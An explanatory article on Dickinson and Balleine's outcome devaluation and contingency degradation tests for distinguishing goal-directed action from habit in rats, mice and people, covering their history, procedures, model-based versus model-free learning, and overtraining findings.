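# Dickinson and Balleine's tests for telling goal-directed action from habit

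## What the two tests are for

Outcome devaluation and contingency degradation are two tests from the psychology of animal learning. Experimenters use them to find out whether an animal performs a learned action because it knows what the action brings and wants that outcome, or because its surroundings trigger the action. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine did much of the work that made these tests standard, mostly with rats.

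The typical subject is a hungry rat in a small chamber with a lever on the wall. When the rat presses the lever, a food pellet (the outcome) drops into a recess (the magazine), and within a few days the rat presses steadily. The press may be a goal-directed action, meaning that the rat presses because it represents that pressing causes pellets and because it currently values pellets. Or the press may be a habit, meaning a response triggered by a stimulus in whose presence the rat learned it, such as the lever or the chamber, regardless of how much the rat now values the pellet.

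Reward builds both goal-directed and habitual control, and both produce the same presses while the rat stays hungry and pressing the lever still produces reward, so watching for longer does not tell them apart. Drummond and Niv (2020) give a human example in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. Someone who has moved house can plan a new way home from work, but may well turn off towards the old address while talking with a friend in the car. Before the move, nobody could have told from the driving alone whether the driver was planning the route or following it out of habit. So the experimenter has to change something, and the two obvious choices are the value of the outcome and whether the action still causes it.

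### What Thorndike and Tolman thought the rat learns

The tests grew out of a dispute among behavioural psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* recounts that their main disagreement was about what an animal learns. Edward Thorndike, and later Clark Hull, held that it learns a link between a stimulus and a response. In their account, a food reward that follows the response strengthens the link, or "stamps it in", but the link contains no information about the food.

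Edward Tolman thought rats learn what leads to what. On his action-outcome account, the rat knows that pressing produces pellets, and it presses when it wants some. His evidence included a 1949 experiment with Henry Gleitman, in which they let rats find food at both ends of a T-shaped maze, then shocked them in one end box without letting them run the maze. When the rats were returned to the start, most turned towards the other end. No rat had been shocked for turning towards the shock box, so a habit of turning that way, stamped in by food, should have persisted.

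Suppose an experimenter takes away a lever that a rat has learned to press for pellets, lets the rat eat pellets, and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The experimenter then runs an extinction test, in which the lever is back but pressing it earns nothing, so the rat cannot learn anything new about pellets by pressing. If Thorndike was right, the rat should press as much as an untreated rat, since neither the sight of the lever nor the movement of pressing had any part in the illness. If Tolman was right, it should press less.

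In the other test, the pellets stay as attractive as ever but arrive whether or not the rat presses, so pressing makes no difference. Tolman's theory predicts that the rat will stop pressing. Thorndike's predicts that it will continue, because food still follows many of its presses and only something unpleasant stamps a response out.

Rats show both goal-directed action and habit. Drummond and Niv report that moderately trained rats press much less after the food is devalued, while extensively trained rats go on pressing for food they no longer want. In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, Balleine describes the same shift for changes in the causal relation between action and outcome, which affect an action early in training but stop affecting it after enough practice. These findings turned a dispute about the nature of learning into a question that experimenters have to answer separately for each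 action, animal and amount of training.

### The belief criterion and the desire criterion

In 1990 Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes turned the two predictions into criteria in "The Intentionality of Animal Action", a paper in *Mind & Language*. They wanted to know when a scientist may explain an animal's behaviour by intentional states, which are mental states that are about something, as a belief about pellets is. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate their answer in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*. A scientist may do so only when experiments of a specified kind show that the action comes from an instrumental belief and a desire interacting rationally. An instrumental belief is a belief that some response causes access to some outcome.

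Explaining an action as goal-directed requires both a belief and a desire. A rat that wants pellets but doesn't know what the lever does has no reason to press it. Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion, which is that the action must depend on knowledge that it causes its outcome. Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion, which is that the action must depend on the current value of that outcome.

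The word "rationally" also matters. The rat in the devaluation experiment fell ill after eating with no lever present, and it has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. If it presses less when the lever returns, it has combined what it learned at the lever, that pressing produces pellets, with what it learned at the food dish, that it now dislikes them.

A rat's beliefs and desires need not be sentences in its head. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, allow that belief-like and desire-like states may be implicit, and may belong to part of the brain's machinery rather than to the whole animal. They distinguish the two by direction of fit. An animal benefits when its beliefs change to match the world, and when the world changes to match its desires. They object to theories that treat both as a single kind of state, prediction, arguing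 that one state cannot represent both that a person's hand is at their side and that they would like it to be around a mug.

### Ruling out Pavlovian approach

Before running either test, the experimenter has to show that the behaviour is instrumental, meaning that the animal performs it because of its consequences. The behaviour could instead be Pavlovian. When a stimulus regularly comes before food, animals respond to the stimulus whether or not responding does them any good. Pavlov's dogs salivated, but other Pavlovian responses look far more like deliberate action. A pigeon will walk up to a light that signals grain and peck it, and a rat may approach and handle a lever merely because the lever signals food.

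The devaluation test alone cannot show that a behavior is goal-directed. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, point out that some Pavlovian responses also change with an animal's motivational state. A pigeon that has eaten its fill may peck less at a light that signals grain, even if it never believed that pecking produced the grain.

An omission schedule, in which the response cancels the food, does expose it. Heyes and Dickinson show the record of one pigeon over forty trials. A small visual stimulus had reliably signalled food, so at first the bird pecked at it on every trial, and each peck cancelled the food. The stimulus therefore stopped signalling food, and the pecking died away. Food then followed the stimulus again, the stimulus became attractive again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice, and Heyes and Dickinson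 say that such cycles can often go on indefinitely.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had interpreted such failures more charitably. In one experiment, by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl retreated when chicks ran towards it and approached when they ran away. The chicks kept running at it, and still reached food about 30% of the time. Allen and Bekoff suggested that this might be often enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. The pigeon's behaviour is evidence against this explanation, at least for pigeons. It started pecking again after trials on which it had *not* pecked and had received food. A bird with a belief about what pecking does should have learned from those trials not to peck.

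Rats press a lever less when pressing prevents food. As another check, experimenters hang a pole in the chamber and reward some rats with food for pushing it left and others for pushing it right. The pole signals food equally well for both groups, so if each group comes to push in the direction that earns it food, the signal cannot explain the difference.

### What the 1994 review argued

Researchers who use the two tests very often cite a review by Dickinson and Balleine in *Animal Learning & Behavior*. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* credits the review with first defining goal-directed control as sensitivity to both outcome value and contingency. Balleine's later chapter cites it for the battery of tests, and Yon and colleagues cite it for the distinction between instrumental beliefs and incentives.

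In their review *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) mainly set out to explain how states like hunger and thirst influence what an animal does. They argue that this influence works through two processes.

One influence on the rat's pressing is Pavlovian. The chamber and its cues have come to predict the pellet, so they raise or lower pressing depending on whether pellets are relevant to the rat's present state. This effect is immediate, even if the rat has never eaten a pellet in that state.

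The other is instrumental. Dickinson and Balleine claim that a rat has to learn what pellets are worth when it is hungry, or when it is full, by eating them in that condition, because hunger does not directly set the value the rat puts on the outcome of its action. They call this incentive learning and liken it to the "cathexes" Tolman proposed in 1949, which were acquired attachments between a drive and particular goal objects. A year after the review, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the result behind the claim in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. They trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. In extinction, the rats pressed about as much as before unless they had already eaten the pellets in the less hungry state.

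The two-part definition that people now cite from the 1994 review is closer to the review's starting point than to its conclusion. The instrumental process it describes already has two parts, knowledge of the contingency and a value for the outcome, and the new thesis is about where that value comes from. The criteria themselves date from the 1990 paper. The contrast with habit is older still, since Dickinson laid it out in 1985 in "Actions and Habits", which dealt with how lever pressing becomes independent of the outcome's value as training goes on. The 1994 review then took up the goal-directed side and its motivation. In "Goal-Directed Instrumental Action", published in *Neuropharmacology* in 1998, Balleine and Dickinson examined contingency and incentive learning together and looked for the parts of the cortex that each depends on. Balleine's chapter also cites the 1998 paper for evidence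 that the effects are selective: when an experimenter degrades the relation between one action and its outcome, the rat's other actions continue unchanged.

### Whether passing warrants talk of beliefs

Beyond their complaint about chicks, Allen and Bekoff argued that nobody can test a single belief attribution in isolation, because a defender can always save it by adjusting some background assumption. They also thought the tests were designed with too little regard for how animals evolved and how they live. Finally, they argued that a behaviour that fails the tests might still be a sign of intentional states, since such states can affect behaviour without any practical reasoning from belief and desire to action.

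Heyes and Dickinson accepted the point about isolation and said they had already done so in 1990. Their example then was a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, sees no change in how hard they work for sugar solution, and concludes that the action is not intentional. The conclusion would be wrong, because the shift does change what the rats do once they have had a chance to drink the solution while thirsty. But Heyes and Dickinson denied that such difficulties excuse anyone from saying when an intentional explanation fails. People readily see purpose in a sunflower turning to the light. Evolution makes much behaviour look sensible in the surroundings that produced it, without any reasoning by the animal, so the only way to tell whether an animal is reasoning is to put it where its usual responses no longer work.

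Heyes and Dickinson seem to have the stronger argument here. Allen and Bekoff may be right that some intentional states never show up in rational action, but then they need to explain how anyone would detect those states, which Heyes and Dickinson say they have not done.

A later doubt concerns animals that pass the tests. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, suspects that even the two criteria carry unnecessary theoretical assumptions. Observers find it convenient to describe behaviour in terms of goals, but it does not follow that anything in the animal's head corresponds to the description. He uses an example from Valentino Braitenberg, who imagined toy vehicles that have only a few wires running from sensors to motors but whose movements look purposeful. The vehicles show the risk of judging by eye, but they are a weaker objection to the tests, since a vehicle wired to drive at lamps would keep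 driving at them even if the lamps lost all value. Hommel also cites evidence that people activate representations of an action's expected effects before they act, so he does not reject internal representations altogether.

### Model-based and model-free learning

The criteria specify what an action must depend on, but not what sort of calculation would produce that dependence. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed an answer from reinforcement learning, the computational theory of how an agent learns from reward which actions to take.

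They identified goal-directed control with model-based learning and habit with model-free learning. A model-based learner predicts what each action leads to and evaluates the prediction when it chooses. A model-based rat would predict that pressing puts a pellet in the magazine and that going to the magazine gets the pellet. Since pellets are now disgusting, it would see no point in pressing. A model-free learner stores how much reward each action has brought, but not which outcome the action produces. A model-free rat would have only a high score for pressing this lever in this chamber. Devaluing the pellet doesn't change that score, because the score contains no information about pellets. It falls only after the rat presses again and gets a disappointing result, usually several times.

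This also explains why it is hard to tell the two learners apart by watching them. With enough experience of a stable task, both settle on the same good choices. In their chapter of the same year, Daw and colleagues remark that an animal's mistakes are a better guide to its method than its successes. Devaluation is a way to provoke a mistake that reveals the method.

The chapter divides the model into three parts: how actions lead from one situation to the next, which outcomes occur in each situation, and how much each outcome is currently worth to the animal. Reinforcement learning researchers normally combine outcomes and their worth into a single reward. Daw and colleagues kept them separate because being full changes how much a pellet is worth to a rat without changing the pellet itself.

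The newer terms match the older vocabulary only loosely. Thorndike's link contains no estimate of value, whereas a model-free learner has one but doesn't represent which outcome the value comes from. The chapter also treats the two kinds of learner as ends of a spectrum, with mixtures in between. Drummond and Niv mention that the brain probably also uses another method, recalling one past episode that went well and repeating it.

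Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain runs both systems at once and, for each decision, uses whichever estimate is more certain. Looking ahead makes better use of limited experience, so it controls behaviour early in training. But each imagined step adds error, so for actions several steps from the food, a well-practised score can become more reliable. That would explain an odd result from Balleine's team, described by Drummond and Niv. The team trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food, and tested them when they were full. The rats kept pressing the lever but mostly didn't pull the chain.

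## How to run and read an outcome devaluation test

To run an outcome devaluation test, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for pellets, makes the pellets less valuable while the lever is out of reach, and checks that the rat now refuses them. The rat then has an extinction test, in which the lever delivers no pellets, followed by a rewarded test, in which it delivers them again. Only the extinction test bears directly on the desire criterion. The other steps help narrow down why the rat did or didn't press less.

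### The procedure, step by step

Devaluation has to happen away from the lever. If the rat fell ill while pressing, it might come to avoid pressing, which a rat acting purely from habit could also do. Some experimenters also induce the illness outside the test chamber, in case the rat comes to dislike the chamber. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats that had worked for saccharin solution drank it in feeding cages in a different room and then received an injection of lithium chloride. The comparison rats drank water before the same injection, so they were just as ill but had no reason to associate the illness with saccharin. The experimenters repeated this until saccharin drinking had dropped by more than 80%, then waited at least two days before testing. Immediately after the extinction test, they offered the rats saccharin again to confirm that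 the aversion had lasted.

The main test must be run in extinction, meaning that lever presses earn no pellets. If presses still earned pellets, even a habit would weaken, because each press would be followed by a pellet that now disgusts the rat. With no pellets delivered, this effect can't explain why the rat presses less than a comparison rat.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports an experiment in which the result depended on whether rats were tested with or without reward. Thirsty rats had to press a lever and pull a chain, in order, to get sugar water. Half were made ill with lithium chloride immediately after the session, and half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In extinction the next day, when no sugar water was delivered, the two groups performed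 the first action equally often. When sugar water was available again in a later session, the groups started at similar rates, but the rats that had been made ill immediately after drinking it soon performed both actions much less. An experimenter who had run only the rewarded session would have concluded that these rats performed the first action less because they already disliked the sugar water, when they did so only after tasting it again.

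During extinction, pressing declines whether or not the outcome has been devalued, because it no longer produces food. Tests are therefore short, often ten to thirty minutes, and the experimenter needs a comparison that shows how fast pressing falls when the outcome has kept its value.

The rewarded test comes last and shows whether the devaluation worked. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that received lithium chloride after eating sucrose pellets ate fewer of them over the following days. In extinction they still pressed as much as rats injected with harmless saline, but they pressed less than the saline rats when pressing earned pellets again. A continued liking for the pellets therefore does not explain why they kept pressing in extinction.

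### Three ways to make the outcome worth less

Pairing a food with illness produces a strong and lasting aversion to that food. Adams and Dickinson used this method in the experiment that established the test, published in 1981 as *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. Some rats then became ill after eating the food they had worked for, over several pairings, until they ate much less of it. The comparison rats also became ill, but not after eating that food. In extinction, the rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less. Because of the second food, both groups had eaten the same things and been through the same illness, so neither general sickness nor a dislike of being fed in the laboratory can explain the difference.

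Feeding an animal one food until it wants no more is quicker, and the effect wears off, so the same animal can serve as its own comparison. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press a lever for either chocolate or vanilla Ensure, a liquid food supplement. On one test day each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had earned, and on another it had the other flavour. The mouse was equally full on both days, but only free access to the earned flavour devalued what the lever had produced. The weakness of this method is that the food may lose only part of its value, or the other food may lose value too.

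The experimenter can also devalue the outcome by changing the animal's hunger or thirst, but this changes more than the outcome's value. Niv, Dayan and Joel, in *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, list three reasons why a rat trained while hungry might press the lever less when full. The pellets may be worth less to it. Being full may make it less energetic generally. Or hunger may have become part of the stimulus that triggers the press, so that a habit weakens when the rat no longer feels hungry.

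To separate these, Niv and colleagues trained hungry rats for fifteen sessions to press for sugar water, then made some of them thirsty instead of hungry. Sugar water is useful in both states, and the thirsty rats drank as much of it as the hungry ones but pressed less in extinction. In a second experiment, rats trained while neither hungry nor thirsty drank more sugar water when they became thirsty but did not press more for it. So after a change of state, pressing can fall even though the outcome has lost no value, or stay the same even though the outcome has become more attractive.

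### Two actions for two outcomes

The neatest control is to train each rat to perform two actions for two outcomes, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar water, and then devalue only one outcome. A rat that feels sick, sleepy or generally uninterested in food should do less of both. Pavlovian associations with the chamber should not favour either action, since the rat has learned to expect both foods there. If the pellets are devalued and the rat stops pressing the lever but keeps pulling the chain, it must have learned which action produces which food.

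The numbers below are invented. Both rats have eaten pellets until they want no more, and the table gives actions per minute.

| | Rat A, lever (pellets) | Rat A, chain (sugar water) | Rat B, lever (pellets) | Rat B, chain (sugar water) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction test | 5 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Rewarded test | 2 | 19 | 3 | 18 |

Both rats slow down in extinction, because nothing they do brings food. Rat A presses much less than it pulls, so its pressing is sensitive to the value of pellets. Rat B presses and pulls about equally. When the lever delivers pellets again in the rewarded test, Rat B nearly stops pressing too, so it did not want pellets, but this did not affect its pressing in extinction. If Rat B had kept pressing 18 times a minute in the rewarded test, the sensible conclusion would have been that it still liked pellets and that the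 experiment had not tested for habit.

To compare animals with different overall press rates, Manusky and colleagues divide the presses made when the outcome is devalued by the total from the devalued and valued tests. The resulting index is 0.5 if the animal is completely insensitive to devaluation and 0 if it stops pressing entirely when the outcome is devalued. The same calculation applied to the two actions gives about 0.26 for Rat A and 0.48 for Rat B.

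Rat B would be hard to produce in a real laboratory because, as Niv and colleagues note, animals trained on two actions for two outcomes tend not to form habits. Experimenters who want to study habits therefore often train a single action for a single outcome and give up the cleaner control.

### Incentive learning, or how a goal-directed rat can look habitual

A rat can also fail the test because it doesn't yet know that the outcome has lost value. Balleine showed this in 1992. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes his experiments in detail. Before training, half of the rats ate some of the pellets while not hungry. All the rats then learned to press for pellets while hungry. After the last session, half of each group had free access to food while the rest stayed hungry, and then all the rats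 had an extinction test.

Full rats that had eaten the pellets only when hungry pressed the lever as much as rats that were still hungry. Full rats that had also eaten the pellets when not hungry pressed less than all the others. Balleine found the same pattern when the reward was a solution of maltodextrin, a carbohydrate, instead of pellets.

Lopez and colleagues repeated the design with thirst. Every rat tasted the sweetened solution before training, some while thirsty and others after drinking all the water they wanted. All the rats were thirsty when they learned to press for it. The table gives extinction pressing as a percentage of pressing in the last training session.

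| State when first tasting the solution | State at test | Pressing in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The 40% group differed reliably from the other three taken together, and those three did not differ reliably from one another. Each group had only eight rats, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the pattern matches Balleine's.

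The rats at 107% had never found out that the solution is less good when they aren't thirsty. The rats in the bottom row had exactly the same lever training and were sensitive to devaluation, so the training had not produced a habit. An experimenter who had run only the rats that first tasted the solution thirsty could have mistaken their behavior for a habit, because those no longer thirsty at test pressed at least as much as thirsty rats. A rewarded test would not have corrected the mistake, because rats that had drunk their fill did press less once the solution returned.

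Lopez and colleagues then used two actions to check that this learning depends on each action's own outcome. Each of 36 rats tasted one solution while thirsty and another while sated, then learned to earn one by pressing and the other by pulling. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they did less of the action that had earned the solution they had tasted while sated. Both actions took place in the same chamber, so the chamber cannot account for the difference.

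Devaluing an outcome with illness may require the same extra step. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then received one dose of lithium chloride to make them ill. The rats pressed less only if they tasted the sugar water again before the test. This suggests that one bout of illness makes a rat likely to find sugar disgusting, but the rat has to experience that disgust before it presses less.

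Robert Rescorla, another psychologist of animal learning, found otherwise. He trained hungry rats to use a lever and a chain to earn different foods, then paired one food with illness once. The rats did less of the action that had earned that food, even though they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues think the results differed because the lever press was further from the food in their own experiments. Their rats had to push open a panel to reach the magazine after pressing, and Rescorla's didn't. The researchers had already found that devaluation immediately reduced panel-pushing, without another taste of the food, and that removing the panel made lever pressing directly sensitive to a change in hunger. The 2005 experiments fit this account. After sugar was paired with illness, rats did less of the last action before it without another taste, but did less of the first action only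 if they had tasted the sugar again.

The animal should consume the outcome while in its new condition before the test. Feeding to satiety includes this step, and so do repeated illness pairings, since the rat encounters the food again at the next pairing, but a change in hunger or thirst does not.

### Overtraining and schedules of reward in rats

In 1982 Christopher Adams varied how long rats trained to press a lever for pellets before he devalued the pellets with illness (described in Smith and Graybiel, *Investigating habits*, 2014). In extinction, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less than rats whose pellets had kept their value, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much.

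Dickinson and Balleine's 1995 experiments on extended training are usually cited as a second demonstration, but their results are harder to interpret. The team varied how long hungry rats trained. After shorter training, rats that had eaten the pellets when not hungry pressed less when tested in that state, as in Balleine's 1992 experiments. After longer training they did not, as if pressing had become a habit. But overtrained rats have also eaten far more pellets while hungry. When the team separated the two factors, they found that the insensitivity came from the extra pellets rather than the extra practice at the lever. Giving overtrained rats more pellets to eat when not hungry also made their pressing sensitive again. Those rats seem to have been relying on an out-of-date value for the pellets, learned while hungry. Adams's result is harder to explain this way, because rats that fall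 ill after eating pellets learn to reject them.

The reward schedule also affects the result. On a ratio schedule, reward depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns about twice as much. On an interval schedule, the first press after some time has passed earns the reward. Pressing faster then brings in little extra, so the rat has less experience of its effort making a difference. Dickinson and colleagues reported in 1983 that, after the same amount of training, rats on interval schedules were insensitive to devaluation while rats on ratio schedules were still sensitive to it.

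The number of training sessions alone is a poor guide to whether a rat has a habit. Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that responding could remain sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. A ratio schedule can hold off habit for a very long time. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule for at least 100 sessions. As a group, they still pressed less if they drank alcohol beforehand, although individual rats varied. A clear signal can instead make habit develop quickly. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that when the lever's appearance signaled each new trial, rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within a few more.

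### Overtraining in people

For many years, the only positive result in people came from Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks on an interval schedule, then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not. The groups had 16 and 15 participants, respectively.

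de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits by overtraining and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to prevent electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. Extra practice did not make them any more likely to go on preventing a shock that could no longer come. Thirty-three trials is little practice for a habit, so this failure alone would not be very worrying. But two of the other experiments used Tricomi's task and also found no effect of training.

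In 2022 Pool, Gera and colleagues reported a preregistered replication of Tricomi's study in four laboratories, with more than 300 participants (*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*). None of the laboratories found a reliable effect of training. When they combined their data with those from the earlier studies, the standardised effect of devaluation was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

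Pool and colleagues then noticed that many participants in both groups had hardly adjusted their responses. Based on exploratory analyses, they suggested that some people, especially those under more emotional stress, had formed habits within a day, so extra training would have no further effect on them.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think a simpler explanation is that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned during the test and could save it for later. The researchers replaced the snacks with money and made one outcome cost money after training. Among 107 participants, overtraining again had no effect, but about two thirds now fell into the group that adjusted clearly, and the others adjusted somewhat. In Pool's data, too, people whose liking for the snack had fallen less tended to change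 their behaviour less. That correlation was only about 0.2, so imperfect devaluation probably does not account for everyone who kept pressing. Still, the money experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single day on this task gives most people a habit.

The failures may have other causes. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* raises the possibility that human habits need weeks or months of repetition. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that people in Tricomi's task can respond at their own pace, which gives them time to override a habit, and that overtraining has shown effects in tasks that force a fast response. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) also failed to detect habits using the other test, contingency degradation.

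### The head-fixed mice and the present evidence

Manusky and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence that overtraining does produce habits in rodents. Their 27 mice pressed a lever with their heads held still, a setup designed for imaging the same brain cells over many days. After the same initial training, one group spent two days on an interval schedule and the other spent seven. In a ten-minute extinction test, the two-day mice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other. The seven-day mice pressed about equally after either flavour. Because both groups worked on the same schedule, the length of training was the main difference between them.

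The researchers did not follow the extinction test with a rewarded one, so the seven-day mice may still have wanted the Ensure, but a further experiment makes this unlikely. In another set of overtrained mice, they temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had linked to habits. After the same prefeeding, these mice pressed less for the devalued flavour. The prefeeding had evidently made the Ensure less attractive, but the overtrained mice with a working dorsolateral striatum had pressed anyway.

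Overtraining can therefore make rodents insensitive to devaluation, most readily when they perform one action for one outcome on an interval schedule. The effect is not reliable enough to infer a habit from the amount of training alone, and *Does time pressure reveal habits?* notes that researchers have not agreed on how many sessions produce a habit. Larger replications of Tricomi's task have not reproduced the effect in people.

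## How to run a contingency degradation test and combine the two results

A rat that presses less for a devalued pellet has learned that pressing produces pellets, but it might keep pressing if pellets started to arrive whether or not it pressed. Contingency degradation, the test of the belief criterion, is used to check this.

### What the experimenter changes

Contingency is a difference between two probabilities, which Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, writes in this form:

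ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose the experimenter divides a session into one-second periods, and the first press in any second has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet. A rat that doesn't press gets nothing, so the contingency is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. The experimenter then gives every second without a press the same 1 in 20 chance of producing a free pellet, which reduces the contingency to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. A rat that never presses now receives about three pellets a minute, the same as a rat that presses every second.

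A press is still as likely to produce a pellet as before, so a rat that presses less must have taken account of the pellets that came when it wasn't pressing.

Hammond introduced this procedure in 1980 with rats that could press whenever they liked. Perez and Dickinson report in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (2019) that the rats had learned to press when there were no free rewards, but did not keep pressing once rewards were equally likely with and without a press.

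An omission test goes further, because pressing cancels food that would otherwise have come. If free pellets arrive with probability 0.05 and a press never produces one, the contingency is −0.05. But the rat's presses now earn nothing, so even a habit should weaken, as it does in extinction. Experimenters can compare these rats with others that receive pellets at the same times whatever they do, but the comparison rats will sometimes press just before a pellet by chance, which may maintain a habit. The two tests are easy to confuse. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, for example, defines contingency degradation as sensitivity to an omission schedule.

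### Problems with free food

Hammond's rats may have pressed less for reasons unrelated to cause and effect. Under the schedule described above, a rat that presses in 20 seconds of every minute would go from about one pellet a minute to about three, so it would spend more time eating and fill up sooner. *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* suggests that free rewards might also strengthen competing behaviour, such as approaching the place where the rewards arrive.

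The standard remedy is to train two actions for two foods and give only one of the foods free. Dickinson and Mulatero did this in 1989 and found that the free food mainly reduced the action that earned the same food. In Balleine and Dickinson's 1998 experiments, rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one for pellets and the other for sucrose. Each action produced its food one time in 20, and one of the foods also arrived free with the same probability in each second without a response. The rats responded less when the action earned the same food they were getting free. If the free food had merely kept them busy, filled them up or drawn them to the magazine, both actions should have declined about equally.

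Using two actions doesn't solve every problem. Free pellets may make a rat tired of pellets in particular, which would turn the procedure into a devaluation test. They can also prompt the action that used to earn them. In *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning*, rats spent 15 minutes with two levers that produced nothing, then received a free pellet or some free sucrose. They resumed pressing, mostly on the lever that had earned that food. During degradation training, this effect could hide what the rat has learned.

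Finishing with a short choice test in extinction, in a separate session when the rat is hungry again, solves both problems. This test can give a different result from the training sessions. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes rats that received a drug treatment targeting connections between the thalamus and the cortex. While food was still arriving, they did less of the degraded action, just like untreated rats. In the extinction test, only the untreated rats still did less of it.

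Competition from the chamber itself is the hardest problem to remove. When pellets arrive for free, being in the chamber comes to predict pellets, which according to many theories of association makes the press a weaker predictor. The two-action design doesn't rule this out, since the chamber predicts only the food that comes free. One check would be to leave the rat in the chamber without levers or food before the test, so that the chamber stops predicting pellets. If pressing recovered, the chamber had been suppressing it. But the competition may not be a flaw, because comparing the press with the chamber could be how a rat works out that pressing makes no difference.

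### One set of rats on both tests

Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016), in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, ran both tests on 30 rats. For 15 days, ten rats received saline, ten a moderate dose of cocaine and ten a high dose. After about a month without injections, all the rats learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate pellets. By the end of training, each press had a 1 in 20 chance of delivering a pellet.

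For the devaluation test, the rats ate one kind of pellet for an hour and then could press either lever for five minutes in extinction. For the degradation test, they had daily sessions with each lever while one kind of pellet also arrived free, with probability 0.05 in each second without a press. The experimenters gave a five-minute choice test in extinction after five days of these sessions and again after ten. The *p* values in the table give the chance of a difference at least that large if degradation had no effect.

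| Group | Devaluation test | Degradation, after 5 days | Degradation, after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline | Pressed less for the devalued food | No reliable difference | No reliable difference (*p* = 0.44) |
| Cocaine, 15 mg/kg | Pressed less for the devalued food | No reliable difference | Borderline (*p* = 0.06) |
| Cocaine, 30 mg/kg | Pressed less for the devalued food | No reliable difference | Pressed the degraded lever less (*p* = 0.02) |

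On the last test, both cocaine groups clearly made a larger share of their presses on the intact lever, while the saline rats showed no reliable preference.

A rat may fail the contingency degradation test only because the experimenter stopped too soon. The saline rats were normal animals that had just passed a devaluation test with two actions, so they knew which lever produced which pellet. Yet after ten days of free pellets, they had not reliably changed how they divided their presses. Halbout and colleagues point out that this learning can take many sessions, and that grain and chocolate pellets are very similar. Normal rats do pass in other experiments. In *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior in a Rat Model*, 17 rats of an ordinary strain pressed the intact lever reliably more than the degraded one, while 11 rats of a hyperactive strain did not.

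Halbout and colleagues suggest that the cocaine rats performed better because the drug strengthened Pavlovian learning. The rats would then have associated free pellets more strongly with the chamber, and that association would have competed more with the one between the action and the pellets. Their better performance therefore does not necessarily mean that they understood cause and effect better.

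### What the rat might be tracking

A rat can pass the test without computing ΔP, and Perez and Dickinson have reason to think it computes something else. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared rats trained on ratio and interval schedules, matching the chance that a press would produce food. Neither group received free food, so ΔP was the same for both and cannot explain why only the ratio rats stayed sensitive to devaluation.

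Perez and Dickinson propose that the rat tracks the correlation between its rate of pressing and the rate at which food arrives. Their model keeps counts of the presses and pellets in each of the last 20 20-second periods and calculates an ordinary correlation coefficient between them. Suppose a rat presses 5, 10, 15 and 20 times in four periods. On a ratio schedule it might receive 1, 2, 3 and 4 pellets, which gives a correlation of 1. On an interval schedule, where extra presses bring little extra food, it might receive 2, 1, 1 and 2, a correlation of 0.

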